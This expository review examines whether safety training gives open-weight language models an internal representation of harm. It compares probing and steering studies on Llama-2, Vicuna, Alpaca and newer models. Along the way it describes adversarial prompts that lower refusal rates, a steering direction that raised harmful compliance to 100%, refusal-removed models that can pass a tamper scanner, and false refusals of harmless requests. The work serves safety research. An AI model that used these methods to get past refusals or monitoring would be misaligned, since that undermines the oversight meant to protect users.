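# Whether Safety Training Gives Open-Weight Language Models an Internal Representation of Harm: Llama-2, Vicuna and Their Successors

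## The question, the models and how probing works

Anyone can download and inspect the trained parameters of an open-weight language model. Most chat versions of these models refuse at least some requests for help with crime or violence, but researchers disagree about whether training a model to refuse also gives it an internal representation of harm. In *HSF*, Qian and Sha (2024) found that harmful and harmless requests fall into separable groups inside three chat models but not inside an uncensored one, and they attribute the difference to safety training. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found the two kinds of request about equally separable in base models, which have had no safety training.

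A base model is a network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. A chat model is a base model trained further on instructions and answers. Safety training, also called safety alignment, is the part of that further training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. If a base model already separates harmful requests from harmless ones, safety training cannot have created the separation. It can only have connected the separation to a behaviour, such as apologising and declining. To determine what safety training contributed, we therefore need to know exactly how each model was trained before researchers examined its internals, and the models in this literature were trained quite differently.

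### The training recipes

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B), each as a base model and a chat model, Llama-2-chat. Meta trained the base models on 2 trillion tokens, or word pieces, of publicly available text. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2* that Meta chose not to remove toxic material from this text, partly so that the models could later learn tasks such as detecting hate speech. An automatic classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents as more likely toxic than not. The developers observed that models trained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples to reach reasonable safety. We would expect this if pretraining had already taught the models to distinguish toxic content from other text, but the observation concerns the models' behaviour and not their internal representations.

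Safety training for Llama-2-chat began with supervised examples. Annotators wrote prompts that they thought might draw out unsafe behaviour, then wrote the safe answers the model should have given. Meta added these pairs to a general training set that grew to 27,540 examples. The guidelines defined harm broadly, covering criminal activity, hateful and harmful conduct, and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. The model learned the pattern quickly, and after collecting a few thousand safety demonstrations Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

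At that stage annotators wrote a risky prompt, compared the model's answers and chose the safest. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and training minimises −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which pushes the chosen answer's score above the other's. Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, because the two aims conflict. It then trained the chat model towards answers that scored well, at first by sampling several answers and fine-tuning on the best. Meta sampled these answers only from the 70B model and fine-tuned the smaller models on the best of them. The 7B chat model, which was examined by Qian and Sha and also by Zhou and colleagues, therefore learned part of its behaviour from a model ten times its size.

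The last technique was safety context distillation. Developers put a short instruction to be safe and responsible in front of a risky prompt, collected the model's more careful answer, and then fine-tuned the model to give that answer without the instruction. They used the safety reward model to decide, for each prompt, whether to use the distilled answer.

Safety training changed the model's behaviour a great deal. An early supervised version of Llama-2-chat wrote a scam email on request, and the final version declined. The final model also refused some harmless requests. Touvron and colleagues at Meta measured a false refusal rate of about 0.05% on ordinary requests, but the rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts that used alarming words with an innocent meaning, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. They note that words such as "bomb" could mislead the model, which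 gives some reason to suspect that refusal tracks vocabulary.

Vicuna was far cheaper to make. In March 2023 LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and several other universities, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 1 base model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to the site ShareGPT. *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS's announcement of the model, puts the training cost of the 13B version at around $300 and warns that the model had "not been sufficiently optimized to guarantee safety". The training had no safety stage. Vicuna learned to reproduce ChatGPT's side of each conversation, including its refusals. This strongly suggests that Vicuna's own refusals are largely copies of ChatGPT's.

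It also makes the label "safety-trained" ambiguous. Qian and Sha count Vicuna among their aligned models. If they are right that alignment produces the separation, then imitating refusals from another company's model must be enough to produce it, without a reward model or safety annotators.

Stanford's Alpaca comes closest to a chat model with no safety training. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, fine-tuned the 7B version of Llama 1 on 52,000 instructions and answers, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 human-written examples. The Stanford group ruled out general deployment partly because they had "not designed adequate safety measures". The lack of those measures makes Alpaca a useful comparison, though an imperfect one, because it would have learned any caution in text-davinci-003's answers. Alpaca was also trained on much less data than Vicuna. *Judging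 LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a later paper from the Vicuna team, lists 4.4 million training tokens for Alpaca and 370 million for the full Vicuna set.

Every Vicuna version up to v1.3 starts from Llama 1, and v1.5, from August 2023, starts from Llama 2, according to the release table in FastChat, the code repository that accompanies Vicuna. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* lists about 125,000 ShareGPT conversations as the data for v1.5.

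| Model | Starts from | Further training | Dedicated safety stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | (base model) | none | no |
| Llama-2-chat | Llama 2 | supervised examples, human feedback, context distillation | yes |
| Vicuna v0 to v1.3 | Llama 1 | shared ChatGPT conversations | no |
| Vicuna v1.5 | Llama 2 | about 125,000 shared ChatGPT conversations | no |
| Alpaca | Llama 1 (7B) | 52,000 generated instructions and answers | no |

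Llama 2, Llama-2-chat and Vicuna v1.5 are well suited to comparison because they share a base model. Llama 2 is the base model itself, Llama-2-chat adds full safety training, and Vicuna v1.5 is fine-tuned on copied conversations. Alpaca and the early Vicunas also share a base model, Llama 1. Alpaca and Llama-2-chat differ in both base model and safety training, and the smaller Llama 1 models were pretrained on half as much text as their successors. If harm were easier to read in Llama-2-chat than in Alpaca, the extra trillion tokens could be the reason.

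### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which the Llama models draw from a fixed vocabulary of about 32,000. The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the 7B models and 80 in the 70B ones. Each layer adds to the vector, using information from earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation, and has several thousand entries. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for each item in the vocabulary, picks the next token, and repeats the process.

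Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the final token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. Researchers usually read that state, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, describe this as the convention.

The last token depends on the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's request. Vicuna's template opens with a sentence about a curious user and a helpful assistant, followed by a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The last token belongs to that final marker, so it is the same for every request, and its starting vector holds no information about what the user asked. If a classifier can tell harmful requests from harmless ones using this token's vector at a higher layer, the model's layers must have moved that information there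 from the words of the request.

The drawback of this convention is that the model is about to answer at the closing marker, so its hidden state there may reflect the coming refusal as much as the harm that prompted it. Zhao and colleagues raise this doubt about the clusters found in earlier work. Their solution, which Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) follow in *HARC*, is to read harmfulness at the last token of the request itself and refusal at the template token after it. Base models never learned a chat template, so Zhou and colleagues tested with both the official chat format and the bare request.

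### Linear probes and differences of means

A probing classifier, as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines the term, learns to predict some property of a text from a model's internal representations of it. A linear probe does so with a weighted sum. For a hidden state h it computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The sigmoid converts the sum to a number p between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the request is harmful. Researchers collect hidden states for prompts with known labels. They then adjust w and b, but not the language model, to minimise −log p on harmful prompts and −log(1 − p) on harmless ones.

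A difference of means needs no training at all. One averages the hidden states of the harmful prompts, averages those of the harmless prompts, and subtracts:

v = mean(h for harmful prompts) − mean(h for harmless prompts).

The result points from the harmless group towards the harmful one. Researchers often scale it to length 1, as Chua and colleagues do, and use it as a direction v in the space of hidden states. To score a new request, they take the dot product v·h, which measures how far the request's hidden state h lies along v.

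Suppose hidden states had two entries instead of several thousand, and six requests produced the values in the table below. The three harmful requests average (3, 2) and the three harmless ones average (1, 1), so v = (2, 1) and the score is twice the first entry plus the second. The right-hand columns use a linear probe with w = (3, −1) and b = −4.5.

| Request | Hidden state | v·h | w·h + b | p |
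|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 1) | 9 | 6.5 | 0.998 |
| Harmful B | (3, 4) | 10 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Harmful C | (2, 1) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Harmless D | (0, 1) | 1 | −5.5 | 0.004 |
| Harmless E | (1, 0) | 2 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Harmless F | (2, 2) | 6 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

Accuracy is the share of requests that fall on the correct side of a cutoff. With the cutoff for v·h halfway between the two averages, at 5.5, requests C and F fall on the wrong side and accuracy is 4 out of 6, or 67%. Moving the cutoff to 4 leaves only F on the wrong side and raises accuracy to 83%, although the model and the direction are the same. AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of cutoff. It is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect ranking. There are nine such pairs here, and the harmful request scores higher in all of them except C against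 F, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

The linear probe classifies every request correctly, with an AUROC of 1.0. Its weight on the second entry is negative, even though the harmful requests have the higher average there, and its weights point 45 degrees away from the difference of means. The two methods therefore give different "harm directions" for the same six points. This happens with real models too, so the direction a study finds is one of many that would separate its harmful prompts from its harmless ones.

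With thousands of entries and only a few hundred training prompts, some set of weights will separate almost any labelling of those prompts, including a random one. Researchers therefore score probes on prompts held back from training; Zhou and colleagues set aside 30% of theirs. But the held-back prompts usually come from the same datasets as the training prompts and share their style, so the score may not show how well a probe works on other kinds of prompts. An out-of-distribution test uses prompts from datasets the probe never saw. According to *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes with accuracy near 100% on familiar data can fall below 30% on such a test.

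Directions can also be used for steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model runs to see whether its behaviour changes. In the example, adding v = (2, 1) to harmless request E moves it from (1, 0) to (3, 1), and both methods would now classify it as harmful. Finding out whether a real model would then refuse the request takes an experiment.

### The 2023 work on Vicuna

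This line of study goes back to October 2023, when Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, set out a general method for finding concepts such as honesty, emotion and harmfulness in a model's hidden states. To find harmfulness in Vicuna-13B, they paired 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, with 64 harmless ones from ShareGPT, and subtracted one hidden state from the other in each pair. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, to get a single direction from these differences. This direction classified held-out instructions with over 90% accuracy.

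Zou and colleagues then tested adversarial prompts, which are written to make a chat model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Vicuna refused 99% of plainly worded harmful instructions, 65% when they came with a hand-written adversarial addition, and 16% with an automatically generated one. Classification accuracy using the harm direction stayed above 90% in all three cases. They concluded that the model had a consistent internal concept of harmfulness and that it must have complied for some reason other than a failure to detect harm.

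They also steered the model. Adding the direction made Vicuna refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. A conditional version worked better. It pushed each hidden state further towards the side it was already on, which strengthened the model's existing classification of the request. Refusals of harmful instructions rose from 65% to 84% with the hand-written additions and from 16% to 83% with the automatic ones, while the share of plain harmless requests that the model answered fell from 94% to 88%.

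The harmless instructions came from ShareGPT, which also supplied Vicuna's training conversations, and the harmful ones came from a purpose-built list. The two sets probably differed in style and in familiarity to the model as well as in harm, so a direction that separates them might reflect any of these differences. The steering results make it less likely that the direction reflects style alone, but it could still reflect a mixture.

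The experiment is now dated, since Vicuna-13B is more than three years old and no one would choose it today for its abilities. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes an established field whose two standard steps are reading a concept and then controlling it. Chua and colleagues work with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model family, at up to 72 billion parameters. Llama 2 and the Vicuna models are still useful for this question because their training methods are public and their base models are available for comparison.

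### Three questions under one heading

There are three separate questions here: whether harmfulness can be read from a model's hidden states, whether the model uses that information when it refuses, and whether safety training put it there. Papers on this subject often start from the finding that a probe separates harmful from harmless requests, conclude that safety training taught the model about harm, and then conclude that the model refuses because it recognises harm. Probe accuracy alone is evidence only that harmfulness can be read from the hidden states, and only if the probe is detecting harm rather than wording.

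Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. In 2023, Zou and colleagues classed prediction accuracy as evidence of correlation and called for further experiments before inferring a cause. In these experiments, researchers stimulate or suppress the activity to look for an effect, remove it to measure what is lost, and restore it to see whether performance recovers. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, for example, uses steering. Pushing hidden states along a harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas pushing them along a refusal direction (one that changes how often the model refuses) tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of the request.

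Steering results also need careful interpretation, because a change in the refusal rate does not by itself identify what a direction represents. A direction can affect refusal for reasons that have little to do with how the model represents harm. For example, in another experiment Zou and colleagues took a direction for happiness from Llama-2-chat 13B and added it to the model's hidden states, which raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 100%.

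Studying a single chat model cannot show whether its information about harm came from safety training. That requires using the same probe, prompts and token position on two models that differ in safety training and as little else as possible. A base model and its chat version nearly meet this condition, though chat training also teaches the model to follow instructions and work with a template. An instruction-tuned model without safety training helps to separate those effects, provided it starts from the same base. If the probe does equally well on both models, safety training did not make harm readable, although it may have strengthened the information, moved it to other layers or tied it to refusal. If the probe does clearly better on the safety-trained model, that is evidence that the training added something.

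## The case that safety training creates the representation

If the internal representations of harmful and harmless requests separate only in models that have had safety training, that training is the obvious explanation. The argument is stronger if the models share a base model, if more safety training widens the separation, and if instruction tuning on data without refusals doesn't produce it. Researchers have reported some evidence of each kind, and the best of it comes from Llama models.

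### Plots of hidden states

Qian, Sha and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-3.5 write a harmless version of each. The harmful requests averaged 15 tokens and the harmless ones 17, so length should not separate them much. They ran both sets through Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-v1.5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Their only model without safety training was WizardLM-30B-Uncensored.

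They took the last token's hidden state after the last layer and used principal component analysis to plot each request along the two directions of greatest variation. A straight line separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones in the three aligned models, but not in WizardLM. They attributed the difference to alignment and built a filter against adversarial prompts on that basis.

A single control is weak evidence, especially when it has four times as many parameters as the models it is compared with. Mistral also fits poorly in the aligned group. Qian and colleagues list it among the models with extensive safety training but later call it poorly aligned. Without added defences, it answered 77% of AdvBench requests, while Llama-2-7B-chat answered none. If a model that complies this often still separates the requests, the separation can't require much safety training.

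Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, had already used the same plotting method on eight chat models. Only two of them, Llama-2-chat and CodeLlama-instruct, had explicitly had heavy safety training. The requests were pairs of "how to" questions sharing a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. Harmful and harmless questions largely separated in the eight models too, although compliance with the harmful ones ranged from 0% for Llama-2-chat to 67% for OpenChat-3.5. Zheng and colleagues did not test base models, so separation may still require some exposure to refusals during chat training. But whether the groups separate does not seem to depend on the amount of safety training.

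A two-dimensional plot can also fail to show a concept that a linear probe can easily detect. Suppose hidden states have three entries. The first varies with topic and has a standard deviation of 10, the second varies with phrasing and has a standard deviation of 5, and the third is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The third entry accounts for less than 1% of the total variance, so a plot of the two directions with the most variance omits it, and the two groups overlap. A linear probe that uses only the third entry still classifies every request correctly.

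A plot of the first two principal components can omit much of the variance. In Zheng and colleagues' data, those components covered 55% of it in Llama-2-chat, 29% in Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 and 23% in CodeLlama-instruct. The overlap in the WizardLM plot therefore shows only that harm was not among the largest sources of variation in that model. Qian and colleagues trained their filter's classifiers on the aligned models. Using only the final token, these classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.999 for Mistral and 0.9999 for Llama-2-chat. They reported no classifier for WizardLM, where one would be most informative.

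Their choice of layer also matters, because the last hidden state is used directly to predict the next token. Llama-2-chat is about to refuse a harmful request and answer a harmless one, whereas an uncensored model is about to answer both. The plots could differ for this reason alone, even if harm were equally readable in the middle layers of both models.

### Probes of Llama-2-chat, Vicuna and Alpaca

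Probe accuracy is better evidence than a plot. In *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes at every layer to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. In Vicuna and Llama-2, test accuracy was above 95% from layer 10 or 11 and rose above 98% in the last layers. It was much lower in Alpaca. Their appendix also plots the requests using t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. The two kinds of request separate after the early layers in Llama-2-7B-chat but stay mixed in Alpaca-7B. They conclude that only safety-aligned models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

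Low variance cannot easily explain the Alpaca probe result, because a probe with enough training prompts can put a large weight on an entry that varies little. But Alpaca differs from Llama-2-chat in more than its lack of safety training. It is built on a weaker base model, Llama 1, which could account for some of the gap. In Zhou and colleagues' matched comparisons, base models did about as well as their chat versions.

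The early Vicunas share Alpaca's base model, so a gap in accuracy between them would suggest that fine-tuning caused it. But Vicuna's training set was more than 80 times larger than Alpaca's, and its higher accuracy could come from training on ChatGPT's refusals or simply from training on much more conversation.

The chat template is another possible cause. Xu and colleagues describe one template for training their probes, which uses Llama 2's format and begins with Meta's standard safety instructions. Alpaca came out before Llama 2 and was not trained on this format. If Xu and colleagues also used the template for Alpaca, the final token was a marker that came before every answer in Llama-2-chat's training but was unfamiliar to Alpaca. Alpaca's layers would then have been less likely to gather information about the request at that token. The safety instructions probably matter less, since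 Zheng and colleagues found that adding them did not noticeably improve the separation.

Token position can greatly affect probe accuracy even within one model. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), linear probes on the tokens that open the assistant's turn reached more than 99.5% validation accuracy, well above probes on the last token the model had generated. A low score at one position may mean only that the information is at another. A weaker base model, an unfamiliar template or a poor choice of token could therefore lower a probe's accuracy or blur a plot, while low variance mainly explains a blurred plot.

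### Google's model scanner

The strongest recent evidence for this view comes from AMS, a scanner Google released in April 2026 to help companies check whether someone has tampered with the safety training of a model they download. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) sets out the scanner's premise that safety training creates a measurable separation between harmful and harmless content, and that some ways of removing that training collapse the separation.

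To measure the separation, the scanner uses 16 pairs of prompts with similar wording, such as a question about building an explosive device and one about building a birdhouse. It scores each prompt along the difference of means at the final token, then computes

σ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation.

The pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances. The scanner repeats the calculation for each layer between 40% and 80% of the way through the model and keeps the largest result. A σ above 3.5 is a pass, and a σ below 2 counts as no safety training detected. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the AUROC is Φ(σ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A σ of 0.69 then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69, and a σ of 2.75 to about 0.97.

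Messenger's results for Llama 3.1 8B come close to the ideal comparison. The base model scored 0.69 and Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 5.67. Dolphin 2.9.4, a version fine-tuned on instruction data with the refusals filtered out, scored only 1.38. Learning to follow instructions therefore did little to raise σ, and something else in Meta's much larger training programme, quite possibly the safety training, raised it far more. Messenger resampled the prompt pairs and got 95% intervals of 0.76 to 2.70 for the base model (its own score falls just outside), 0.46 to 2.39 for Dolphin and 4.03 to 10.30 for Meta's version. The gap is too large for the choice of pairs to explain. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) cites the 0.69 as "confirming the absence of safety structure" in base models.

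Results from other model families do not support such a general conclusion. Messenger's main set of models includes only Llama base models, but an appendix gives scores for the base versions of Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2.

| Model | σ, base | σ, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 5.67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 8.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.75 | 4.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.29 | 4.66 |

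Gemma's base model passes the scanner's safety check and scores slightly higher than the version with safety training. Qwen's base model falls in between. A defender of the view could reply that Gemma's pretraining text may have included chat transcripts with refusals. That would preserve the link between refusals and the separation, but the separation would then come from pretraining.

Harm may be readable even when σ is low, because the scanner measures separation only along the difference of means. The six invented requests used earlier to explain probes have a σ of about 2.3, low enough to trigger a warning, yet a linear probe classified all of them correctly. Mistral may be a real example. Messenger measured a σ of 1.39 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.84, whereas Qian and colleagues' classifier reached 0.999 on v0.2. The two studies used different versions,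 layers and classifiers, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

Messenger used leave-one-out validation to test the scanner on 14 model configurations from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. He set the thresholds using 13 models, classified the remaining one, and repeated this for each model. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly (71%). It misclassified Mistral; DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune that scored 5.45; and two models whose weights had been edited to stop them refusing. Messenger argues that the scanner was right about Mistral and the label was wrong, since the model complied with 95% of harmful test requests. His argument is reasonable, but it shows how much the accuracy figure depends on the labels.

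Fourteen cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if they were independent, 10 correct out of 14 would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 45% to 88%. They are far from independent, because nine of the 14 are Llama models or derived from them, including both base models and all three uncensored fine-tunes. The set includes only one Qwen model and one Mistral model. The scores are also noisy. Across the three concepts the scanner tests, 62% of the scores have 95% intervals that cross the pass threshold. Messenger calls the work an initial demonstration and leaves detection rates in the wider population of models to later research.

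### Does more safety training widen the separation?

If safety training creates the separation, stronger training should produce more of it. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, tested this on small networks trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with something to perform it on, and the researchers marked some combinations unsafe. They first trained the networks to carry out all the tasks, then used several safety training methods to make them output a null token for unsafe inputs.

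For each input they took the average activation a and compared its distance from the two group averages:

τ = ‖a − mean(unsafe)‖ − ‖a − mean(safe)‖.

τ is positive for inputs closer to the safe group and negative for inputs closer to the unsafe group. The gap in τ between the groups grew with more effective training methods and higher learning rates. It widened again when Jain and colleagues moved the networks' weights further in the direction that safety training had taken them. They then compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions on 500 safe and unsafe instructions and found a similar pattern.

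These experiments are good evidence that safety training can separate the groups, but the artificial language makes the result easier to get. The networks' earlier training did not treat unsafe combinations differently, so they could have learned the category only from safety training. Llama 2, by contrast, had been trained on a great deal of text about crime, violence and their consequences before its safety training began.

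The measure also favours the chat models. Jain and colleagues averaged activations over output tokens as well as the end of the input, so after safety training they were partly comparing a model that was refusing with one that was answering. Because τ measures distance, it can also grow without the groups becoming easier to tell apart. For example, two groups centred on 0 and 1 with a spread of 0.01 are already perfectly separable, so moving the second group to 10 leaves the AUROC at 1.0. The Llama results are therefore equally consistent with safety training creating the separation and with it enlarging one that already existed.

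A cleaner test would start from a single instruction-following model and add only safety training. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a pair of this kind, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B. RealSafe's safety training used about 15,000 examples, roughly 10,000 of them plain harmful requests and the rest adversarial prompts. Running the same probes on both models would show whether safety training made harm easier to read or only moved the groups further apart.

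## The case that pretraining supplies it

On the opposing view, a model learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones while it learns to predict text, and safety training only connects that distinction to refusing. On the internet, warnings and news reports follow questions about bombs, and lists of tools follow questions about birdhouses, so a model that confused the two would predict both badly. Safety training is short compared with pretraining. Llama-2-chat picked up safe answers from a few thousand demonstrations, which is easier to explain if it could already recognize harmful requests and only had to learn how to respond to them.

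If pretraining supplies the representation, base models should separate harmful from harmless requests about as well as their chat versions do. A direction fitted on a base model should also work on the chat model trained from it.

### Probing base and chat models layer by layer

Zhou and colleagues compared base and chat models from five families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon), with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Vicuna v1.5 is fine-tuned from Llama 2, so only four of the families had separate pretraining. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and two similar collections, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues sampled 500 prompts and held back 30% for testing.

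They trained two classifiers on the last token's hidden state at every layer. One was a linear support vector machine, which uses a weighted sum, as a linear probe does, but picks the weights that leave the widest gap between the groups. The other was a small neural network with one layer of 100 neurons, which can also learn curved boundaries. The two showed similar trends, which suggests that a weighted sum is enough to recover the information.

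Accuracy was close to chance on the token's starting vector, before any layer had processed it. It approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% a few layers later. Base models did about as well as chat models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining, and that safety training acts in the middle layers, where it ties those concepts to the opening words of an answer or a refusal.

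Their appendix also plots the hidden states with t-SNE, the method Xu and colleagues used on Alpaca. In most of the chat models, harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate groups after eight or nine layers. They did not in the base models, even though the classifiers could sort those models' hidden states with over 95% accuracy. The mixed t-SNE plot for Alpaca is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an internal representation of harm. The plots do suggest that chat training makes harm a larger source of difference between prompts' hidden states, which would fit the widening gap that Jain and colleagues measured.

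### What the overfitting control randomised

Zhou and colleagues offer two reasons to think that their classifiers were not simply overfitting. The first, near-chance accuracy on the starting vectors, is weak evidence because in the chat format those vectors are identical for every request, so no classifier could separate them.

The second is an experiment with random labels. Zhou and colleagues randomly split the 500 harmless prompts into two classes of 250 and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. Average accuracy was about 50% on bare prompts. In the chat format, it was still about 50% for Llama 2 and Vicuna but 66% or 67% for Mistral and Llama 3. An uneven test set seems a likelier cause than the attention mechanism that Mistral and Llama 3 use, which Zhou and colleagues suspect. No mechanism can help a classifier predict random labels on prompts outside its training data, but always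 choosing the more common label would give two-thirds accuracy if that label were twice as common as the other.

The control experiment included no harmful prompts, and Zhou and colleagues never shuffled the harmful and harmless labels. It shows that the classifiers do not find patterns where none exist, but results on the 30% of prompts held back for testing had already largely shown this. It cannot show that the classifiers separate the two original groups by harm. In a companion test, the same classifiers distinguished GPT-4's harmless prompts from Claude's with about 95% accuracy, so they can score that high without any difference in harm.

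If the two groups of prompts are easy to separate, base and chat models will both score close to 100%, and the test won't detect any improvement from safety training. Harder prompts or a stricter measure would make a difference easier to see.

### Fitting a direction on small models

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) used both. The study covers 12 small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each of four model families supplies a base, a chat and a refusal-removed version. A refusal-removed model is a chat model whose weights someone has edited to stop it from refusing.

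Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca's training data, and used another 50 of each to choose the layer. The test set included three collections not used in the fitting: harmful requests from HarmBench, harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that sound alarming. Llorente-Saguer also removed the final punctuation from every prompt, because checking for it was enough to separate the AdvBench requests from the Alpaca instructions almost perfectly.

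Base models have no chat template, so Llorente-Saguer gave all 12 models the bare request. For each entry of the hidden state, the method keeps the largest value found at any token, so it does not depend on the model gathering information at the last one. One of the directions is the ordinary difference of means. Another starts from there and adjusts the weights w to maximise

U(w) = average of sigmoid(w·(h for a harmful prompt − h for a harmless prompt)) over all such pairs.

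AUROC scores each pair as either right or wrong, but the sigmoid allows scores in between, so small changes in w change U and an optimiser can improve U step by step.

Across the 12 models, the optimised direction had a mean AUROC of 0.982, and the difference of means had 0.975. The table gives the optimised direction's results for the base and chat models. Detection is the share of harmful requests caught at a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts.

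| Family | AUROC, base | AUROC, chat | Detection, base | Detection, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.836 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.840 | 0.794 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.819 | 0.857 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.713 | 0.766 |

The base model did slightly better than the chat model in Qwen3.5 and slightly worse in Llama and Gemma, but their 95% intervals overlap in every family. Detection was well below its maximum, so a large advantage for the chat models would have been visible. The versions with refusal removed scored about as well as the others. Performance also stayed high on the withheld collections, with an average AUROC of 0.979 when the harmful requests came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from XSTest.

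### Moving a direction from base to chat

Two models could separate harmful requests in different ways. To test whether they share a representation, Llorente-Saguer took the difference of means from each base model and applied it unchanged to the chat model at the same layer.

| Family | Angle between base and chat directions | AUROC on chat model: own direction | AUROC on chat model: base direction | Detection: own direction | Detection: base direction |
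|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.643 | 0.597 |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.821 | 0.815 |
| Llama 3.2 | 39° | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.827 | 0.754 |
| Gemma 3 | 73° | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.751 | 0.175 |

In three families, using the base model's direction lowered AUROC by at most 0.010. Gemma 3 was the exception: its direction turned by 73 degrees between the base and chat models, and detection fell from 0.751 to 0.175. Harm remained just as readable in the chat model, but along a different direction. Llorente-Saguer leaves the cause open, and a single 1B model isn't enough to establish whether safety training or some other part of chat training caused the change.

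An angle alone is a poor guide to how well a direction will transfer. Suppose the harmful and harmless hidden states form two round clouds of equal spread. Turning the direction by an angle θ then multiplies the separation σ by cos θ, and AUROC is Φ(σ/√2), as before. For Gemma, cos 73° is about 0.29, which would cut the AUROC from 0.979 to about 0.72, but it fell only to 0.922. Much of the turn was probably towards directions along which the prompts hardly vary, which affects the scores little.

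The transfer result also holds for larger models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to the developers' chat versions. The 450 prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmful and harmless questions that use the same alarming words, such as how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process (a running program). Each probe's input was the average of the hidden states of the last eight tokens, and Tsatsos tested it only on types of question absent from its training data.

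| Base model | AUROC on base model | Same probe on chat model | Chat model's own probe | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 34° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17° |

These scores are far enough below 1.0 to leave room for improvement, and the chat models' own probes scored 0.016 to 0.052 higher than the base models' probes. This difference is a rough estimate of how much chat training helps a probe detect harm, and it is small compared with the gap between a base model's score and guessing. Safety training may not account for all of this gain, because Tsatsos ran the same test on reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the same four base models on its own model's output, and they also gained 0.003 to 0.026.

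The probes did worse on a second benchmark, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84 on the base models, but they still performed no worse when applied to the chat models. Tsatsos also checked whether the direction for harm rotates more than others. In the DeepSeek models, directions for unrelated properties, such as prompt length, rotated by similar amounts. A 30-degree rotation therefore doesn't show that further training changed the model's representation of harm in particular.

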